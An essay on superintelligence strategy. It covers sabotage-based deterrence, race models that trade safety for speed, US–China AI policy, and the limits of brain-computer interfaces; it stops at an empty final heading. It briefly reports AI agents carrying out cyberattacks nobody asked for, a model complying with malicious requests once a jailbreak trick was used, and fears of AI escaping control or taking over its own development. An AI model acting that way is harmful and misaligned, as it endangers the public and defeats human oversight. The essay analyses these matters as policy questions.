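Governments can't estimate p well if they can't see what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from two American administrations said they were surprised. Arnold also fears false alarms, such as a government mistaking a rival's national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence.

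False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in 20 would really lead to dominance, and a spy agency raises the alarm for 90% of those and for 10% of the harmless ones. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the project is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

A government with the 18% threshold from above would strike, and about two thirds of its strikes would hit harmless projects.

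Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this is circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat but would get inspections only if the threat worked. His objection is strongest before the rivals have agreed to share anything.

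They also disagree about what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. Critics reply that a country can approach this point in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Recent events support the critics. AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents do more of its research each month, but people are still involved and nobody can name a day when either company crossed a line. Abecassis also fears that the last stretch could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

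Vague red lines can still deter. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear strategy of 2018 stated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It didn't define "sufficiently", and no country has taken down the American power grid. But everyone recognises an attack like that once it happens. Abecassis would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, though this would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. He has since helped draft a treaty of this kind, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues).

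### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks could reliably stop a project, because its owner could rebuild data centres, spread the work across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. Protecting them could therefore help rivals catch up, even if it worked.

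Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In war games about AI he has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both countries' progress, but he hadn't seen any attack stop AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game may not behave like governments.

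Whether a delay is enough depends on how far ahead the leader is. The best public Chinese models are only months behind, so a six-month delay could erase much or all of the American lead. The same delay would do little against a project five years ahead. The United States would probably respond by sabotaging Chinese projects, which would restore some of its lead.

Even if sabotage worked, the threat of it might not persuade a state to halt its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that halting voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. If the project has a 40% chance of surviving, a state that stops gives up that chance of success. The threat therefore deters only if failure brings a further penalty or stopping brings a reward.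 Abecassis concludes that MAIM would need threats against targets other than AI, which would make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that sabotage makes a race more expensive and pushes developers towards less threatening methods, and that a state that carries on reveals its intentions. This is plausible, but these effects fall short of deterrence, and what they call "sober next steps" against such a state could include war.

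The leader may also doubt the threats. China has often issued "final warnings" that led to nothing, and most people regard training an AI as normal business but a missile attack on a data centre as an act of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that many policymakers probably still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Small acts of sabotage could show that a state is serious, but the target would also learn what to defend.

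### The months before a breakthrough

Preventive war is less likely while states don't believe in superintelligence, but that disbelief could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Arnold describes how fear could then escalate, as each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and so considers attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the risk of preventive war is greatest when the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

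Efforts to protect nuclear weapons could make this period more dangerous too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect worried governments to build more warheads and let lower-ranking officers launch them, which would make an accident more likely. Several nuclear powers have said that a human will stay "in the loop" for any launch decision, but they have not agreed on what this means or how to enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries take in using AI with nuclear weapons will depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it.

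In 2026, two of the RAND critics proposed alternatives that rely less on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever an adversary's AI makes possible, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that is confident it could withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand.

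This advice partly conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see heavily protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, so they want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Protecting submarines and command networks carries less of this risk, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to fire first.

For now, nuclear deterrence favours a world with several powers. The leading countries' AI systems are months apart, while the equipment needed to disarm a major nuclear power would take years to build. A secret software breakthrough could change that. A war could also start without one, because the p in the condition for a strike is only what a frightened government believes, and that government could attack a project that would never have brought dominance.

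## How does a race change when competitors believe the winner takes all?

The belief that the winner takes all could start a war, and it also affects how carefully people build AI. If developers think the winner will dominate the world and subject everyone else, they will accept dangers they would never accept for a larger share of the market. The belief can do harm even if it is false, because a carelessly built system can cause a disaster without being capable of ruling the world.

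The Manhattan Project was largely a race against an opponent that had dropped out. Scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. By mid-1942 German officials had concluded that they could not build one in time for the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing how little progress Germany had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned there would be no German bomb, but almost all of his colleagues kept working.

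### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

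A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. People who believe the winner takes all and distrust the likely winner will have an e close to 1.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut safety too.

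The cuts stop when a further small cut, ε, no longer pays. It would raise a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing. But it would also add ε to the risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. In the example, s is 0.5. Neither team can now do better by changing its safety alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

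If e were 0.75, the chance of disaster would be 33%, and at 0.5 it would be zero. So if both teams believe a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, when it would really be only half as bad, their mistake raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

### More rivals and more information

The next table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

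| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

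Knowledge also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ, which would give the second team a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The leader can therefore take precautions up to

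s = Δ / e

before the second team has a reason to overtake. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can afford complete safety.

This is a good theoretical argument for having a clear leader, and AI companies are roughly in this position, since benchmarks and product releases show more or less who is ahead. But the formula implies that a leader needs a larger lead to be equally safe if its rivals expect it to dominate them. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, while at e = 1 the same lead allows only half that safety.

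Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety precautions only put a company at a disadvantage. But customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so some precautions help a company compete.

### A disaster that drops out of the comparison

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of a disaster may not make competitors more careful if it would hurt everyone equally. In this model, two countries decide when to deploy AGI. Safety research gradually raises the probability that the AGI does what its owner wants, but a country that waits for more research may lose to the other.

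Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss that each country would suffer in a catastrophe, and S the share of V that goes to the country that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Coming first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π),

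however large D is. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value for the first country only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each country would rather deploy AGI than let the other do it, although both expect to lose.

Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000, π is 80% and the second country gets nothing. The lower threshold is then 12.5 and the upper one is 262.5. If V is 100, the first country's expected payoff is −130 and the second's is −200, whereas both would get zero if neither deployed. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

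Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because AGI would let its owner dominate the loser economically and militarily. The model therefore can't be evidence that the winner takes all. But the suicide region persists even when the winner's advantage is smaller, and in the example it closes only when the second country gets about 49% of the value. A rival that catches up within a few months might get close to that share, and then there would be little reason to hurry.

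A more important assumption is that the rival will deploy AGI if the first country waits. Suppose the rival would instead deploy with probability q. In the example, waiting then has an expected value of −200q, so if q is below 65%, waiting is better than deploying, which has an expected value of −130. If D doubles, that threshold rises to about 83%. So a worse catastrophe does make countries more cautious, as long as each thinks the other might wait too.

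Tan justifies the assumption by modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In a 2025 RAND paper that Tan discusses, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon instead let both countries choose before the race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. They and Tan disagree mainly about whether either country can still be persuaded that the other will wait.

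The catastrophe also matters if one side thinks it is more careful than the other. Its advantage from going first then grows by

D × (π of its own AGI − π of the rival's AGI).

In the example, a difference of ten percentage points adds 100 to an advantage of 70. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. If two competitors each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both will race harder the more they fear a catastrophe.

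### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for an American lead without claiming that the winner takes all. Anthropic expects a contest with no finish line, and wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. One reason is that the best AI could let China's government surveil and repress people without needing many human helpers. Anthropic also expects AI to shape the military balance and to speed up research on chips and biotechnology.

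The other reason is safety. If Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' formula would predict this when a lead is small and public. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

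Anthropic thinks the United States can get such a lead by restricting China's access to computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have kept up partly by using smuggled chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three. These measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic also claims that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with how slowly the American armed forces have adopted AI.

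By September, Amodei (2026) had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leaders should slow down too. He gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

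But Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed down more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could take the lead, run the same risks of losing control, and end up "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". The American lead is only a matter of months, too short to allow the year or two that Amodei wants. He needs either a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, and he asks for both export controls and talks with China.

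The cyberattacks are an early test of Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to win or lose. The attacks helped persuade the head of a leading company to argue for slowing down, which is evidence against the prediction, but his refusal to give up the lead supports it.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months of research. The extra chips could speed up research and also run more AI workers across the economy. If this is right, losing a few months would matter much less than Amodei fears. Parrack notes that the argument could fail, for example if export controls collapse or if China pools its computing power and the United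 States can't. *America First*, a blog post from August, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since the case for global coordination assumes that China might otherwise overtake it.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes any slowdown and sides with President Trump, who had declared that whoever wins AI wins. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

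### The security dilemma

A longer American lead might reassure Washington while alarming Beijing. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds, and both can end up in more danger although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. It is still unclear whether AI will favour attackers.

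Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard replies that China might instead conclude it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI could lead to conflict and prevent a global agreement on AI safety.

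Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he wants people who fear a Chinese lead to say what China would lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. A lead is dangerous if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through cyberattacks. Bauschard also thinks Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the same risk, but that risk makes Chinese domination less likely.

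Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to racing even if one grants that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice, using invented payoffs of which only the order matters:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives each country a better result in both columns, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is more dangerous than these payoffs imply, because it could lead to loss of control, preventive war and a series of disruptions that societies can't absorb. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, unless perhaps the rival is certain to race.

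The argument depends on how much danger racing adds. Suppose it lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. If the rival holds back, holding back too is now best, at 3 against 2. If the rival races, racing is still better, at 1 against 0. Let q be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then better when

3(1 − q) > 2(1 − q) + q,

which means when q is below 50%. A country that thinks its rival will probably race should race too, and its rival may then reason the same way. Two countries that both prefer restraint can therefore end up racing because they misjudge each other.

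Rendall and colleagues add that a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder. They are sceptical of Aschenbrenner's plan to win a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. For this to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, either get China to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government, and care enough about safety to use the time well. They doubt that the last condition would be met because the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

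Competitors could instead try to make everyone's AI safer, if necessary by acting alone. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch by either side would have hurt both. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country could benefit from sharing research on how to prevent that. Sharing is harder with AI than with nuclear locks because methods that make an AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

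### Racing for superintelligence or for adoption

American politicians often talk as though the race is already on. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan for AI has "Winning the Race" in its title. But the government has not consistently acted as if the winner would take all. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China, its main rival, under certain conditions. It would probably not do this if it expected the first superintelligence to decide its survival. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, but by May the bill had not passed the Senate.

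Much of American policy aims to get other countries to use American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the American delegation promoted adoption and exports in February and rejected global governance of AI. By the autumn the government was more open to talks about safety. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described a dialogue on AI planned for September, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence that encourages companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

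China's policies emphasize adoption even more. Its AI+ initiative promotes AI throughout the economy and government, and Beijing prioritizes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasts Chinese state planning, which has produced a lead in physical AI, with private American investment in larger and more sophisticated agents. It also finds that Chinese policymakers have strong reasons to build a self-reliant chip industry and lower the cost of computing.

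Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese companies' habit of publishing their best models fits this view, since a country seeking world domination through AI would probably keep them secret.

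The evidence has gaps, though. A secret programme would leave few public traces, and China may be holding back because it lacks chips rather than ambition. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Anthropic also reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open models, although they could have commercial reasons for that.

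The clearest race for superintelligence is between American companies, which have private money and say openly that they are trying to build it. The American and Chinese governments compete more over who uses AI, who sells it and who makes the chips. Both countries can do well in that contest, because a robot in a Chinese factory doesn't stop an American factory from installing one. The contest still affects how powerful each country is. Anthropic thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster.

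Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing. With the invented payoffs above, Chinese leaders would only have to think that the United States is more likely than not to be racing.

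## Could brain-computer interfaces produce a single dominant actor?

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have not set off a race like the one in AI. By November 2026 Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, had put implants into only just over 30 people, all in medical trials. People who think BCIs could make someone dominant see three ways it could happen. People with implants might outthink everyone else, or they might merge with AI so closely that they gained its abilities. Or a ruler might use implants to monitor and steer his subjects, which wouldn't require making anyone smarter.

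### Reading and writing signals

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. To detect these pulses, a surgeon removes a circular piece of the patient's skull, and Neuralink's robot sews fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the patient tries to move a hand, software recognises the pattern of pulses and moves a cursor instead. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first recipient of the implant, Noland Arbaugh, who had the operation in January 2024. Before that, he controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

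Speech implants use the same principle. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a system that counts pulses on 192 channels every 50 milliseconds and estimates which speech sound the patient is trying to make. A language model then turns the sounds into sentences, at 62 words a minute with almost a quarter of the words wrong. The system reads commands to the muscles, so it does not reveal the patient's private thoughts.

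A device writes to the brain by passing current through electrodes, which changes the activity of nearby neurons. Doctors use this stimulation to ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and some experimental implants use it to produce a sense of touch, but no device can write a fact or a skill into the brain.

Engineers often measure an interface in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. English carries about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next, so Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put a typist working at 120 words a minute at 10 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that needs no surgery and found it more than ten times slower than a mouse. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh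 had reached 8 bits per second in a cursor game, while its own engineers scored about 10.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfingers headband, pointing | | 0.3–0.5 |
| Implant that decodes handwriting | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech | 62 words a minute | About 5, ignoring errors |
| Mouse, pointing | | 5–6 |
| Neuralink implant, pointing | | 8 |
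| Skilled typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Reading a script aloud | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Scores for pointing and for language aren't strictly comparable, but none of these implants beats a skilled typist. They can transform a paralysed person's life, but a healthy person would gain nothing from one.

The companies' immediate aims are medical. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists trials of device control and speech, and a coming trial of artificial vision. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November the US regulator let the company begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Its competitor Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, has raised $200 million and in June was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets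 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is working on using ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes, and hopes eventually to join human and artificial intelligence. In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies set goals of technical breakthroughs by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030.

### Enhanced people against copied AI

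In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and people can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the skull. The eyes already carry a great deal of data into the brain. The slow part is making sense of the data, and a faster connection to the brain wouldn't speed that up.

Zheng and Meister's measurements support him. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, but they estimate that people act on only about 10. Their estimates for particular tasks range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. Slow movements don't seem to be the reason for the low rate. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took in the cube's arrangement, about 65 bits, in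 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

The figure is less certain outside conscious tasks. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans could exist. Even Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in high data rates, puts the bottleneck below 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer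 Interfaces*, which would allow perhaps a fivefold gain over typing.

Suppose, generously, that an interface raises someone's output tenfold, from 10 to 100 bits per second, and that the person can think of useful things to say that quickly. A rival runs 1,000 copies of an AI, each producing 10 bits per second, the ordinary human rate. Together the copies produce 10,000 bits per second, 100 times as much as the enhanced person. Even if they coordinate so badly that useful output grows only with the square root of their number, they produce about 316 bits per second, roughly three times as much as the person.

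For most work, even a tenfold rise in output would save little time. Suppose a military planner spends 20% of her day typing and talking, and the rest reading, thinking and waiting. If the first part becomes ten times faster, her work speeds up by only

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/10) ≈ 1.22.

Her employer could implant more planners, but each would need an operation and could resign, change sides or refuse an order.

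An interface can still help when the brain recognises something before the hand can respond. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a project in which analysts searched images about ten times faster when scalp sensors detected their brains' reactions. That advantage lasts only until software can find the targets without an analyst.

### Writing knowledge and linking brains

The most promising reply to the bandwidth argument is that a device could speed up input to the brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at the human limit, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than four gigabytes. A device that could write usable knowledge to the brain at a million bits per second would deliver the same amount in about nine hours. If only one country had such a device, it could train a surgeon or a weapons designer in a day.

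Nobody knows how to build a brain-computer interface that lets people download packages of skill and knowledge. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may be easier than it sounds, because brains and neural networks seem to represent the world in similar ways. A fairly simple translation between the two might then be enough. The post treats the speed at which a device can read from and write to the brain as the only fundamental obstacle.

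Jiang disagrees about physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles and years of correcting errors by ear. Copying her brain activity into someone with different hands would give the recipient instructions suited to a different body. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain, which would matter more to a strategist than physical skills. Bostrom's worry applies there too, because each brain stores concepts in its own way and a device would have to learn a separate translation for every user.

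Linking brains might also let people share mental images directly, which faster typing can't do. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023), the engineer Vikash Gilja suggests that Musk imagines sending such an image straight into another person's cortex. Designers who shared images this way might waste less time misunderstanding one another. But each person would still have to interpret the images, and a team of ten linked people is small compared with 1,000 copies of an AI, which can already exchange files exactly.

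Zheng and Meister admit that nobody can explain the limit of 10 bits per second. A single neuron can transmit about that much, and the brain seems to have enough neurons to pursue many lines of thought at once, yet people pursue only one. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to rule out an interface that removes the limit, but this uncertainty doesn't show how to build one.

AI could shorten the search. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* predicts that models trained on recordings from many patients could cut the time needed to adjust a decoder to each new patient from hours to minutes. But an AI that can work out how the brain stores knowledge would probably also be an excellent researcher in other fields, so its owner would already have a large advantage before surgeons operated on the first healthy volunteer.

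### Merging with AI

The hope in merging with AI is that the person supplies goals and judgement while the AI does most of the work, so the person doesn't have to outthink it. A fast interface would help, because someone who directs many agents can run out of time to instruct them. A manager speaking 160 words a minute can say 9,600 words an hour, enough to direct 320 agents if each needs a new 30-word instruction every hour and the manager does nothing else. An interface ten times as fast would raise that to 3,200 agents.

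The manager would also have to make almost one decision a second about what 3,200 agents should do. At that speed she would mostly approve suggestions the AI had prepared. She could get nearly the same result without surgery by speaking to one AI that managed the others. The gain from merging more closely with AI therefore depends on whether human judgement still improves the result and, if so, whether people can exercise it faster than they can talk.

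Jiang expects software to anticipate more and more of what a user is about to say, which would raise the measured speed. But a brain prepares many words and actions that the person then rejects, so the user has to take time to confirm which ones she means. If she stops confirming them, messages go out faster, but some won't be what she meant to say. A ruler who governed this way might seem to be the most powerful person in the world while the software made most of the choices.

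### Would a lead in implants compound?

Yudkowsky suggested that people with BCIs might design the next BCIs. This feedback loop would be much slower than the one in AI software. Suppose each generation of implants takes five years, one for design and four for animal tests, operations, trials and training. If the current implants made designers twice as fast, the next generation would still take four and a half years. A government could move faster by skipping most of the trials, but it would be experimenting on the brains of the people it most needed.

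Expansion is also slow. Neuralink carried out about 30 implants in just under three years, or about one a month, although a large programme could do far more. A company can copy an AI model in hours and replace every copy with a better one overnight, but replacing an implant takes another operation. Early adopters could be left with old hardware while a later entrant's users received the new version, so being first might even become a disadvantage.

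The first developer would find it hard to prevent imitation. In November Neuralink received a patent on an interface made of living neurons that would grow into the brain from its surface. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that two of the named inventors, Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, had left to found the rival Science Corporation in 2021. A patent may keep competitors from selling a copy in the United States, but it also makes the design public, and a foreign government could ignore the patent.

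Several companies are also trying to avoid surgery. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech wants to read the brain with ultrasound. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports on Subsense, whose method involves inhaling nanoparticles. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed image of blood vessels taken through an intact skull, and the company has published its software and data for anyone to use. Aleph estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. If one of these methods worked well, it could erase a lead in electrodes, and it would spread much faster than surgery.

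### Control of the software

A supplier could gain leverage without being far ahead of its competitors if enough people depended on its implants. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, uses the term "cognitive chokepoints" for the cloud platforms and interfaces that users' thinking might come to rely on. Carter compares them to financial networks, which let a few governments cut others off from international payments. Carter also warns that a country that adopts Chinese devices could import content controls or data-export rules along with them, and that American companies might exploit users' data.

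A supplier's power over its users depends on what happens when it withdraws. Someone who uses an implant to speak would lose her voice. According to Zheng and Meister, the main makers of retinal implants have already gone out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. A healthy general who lost an enhancement would be as capable as he was before he got it, unless he had forgotten how to work without it. Cutting off all of a country's enhanced workers could be expensive for the country, but it would still have its army.

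A device that writes to the brain is more dangerous, because whoever controls its software could change a user's mood or judgement without the user noticing. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes the risk of "brainjacking", in which an intruder takes over an implant through its wireless connection. If a country's leaders had such implants, one supplier or hacker might influence all of them. The essay proposes decoding signals on the device, so that raw recordings never leave it, and strictly limiting what stimulation software may do. A cautious government could also bar its leaders from having implants.

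### A ruler who reads and steers minds

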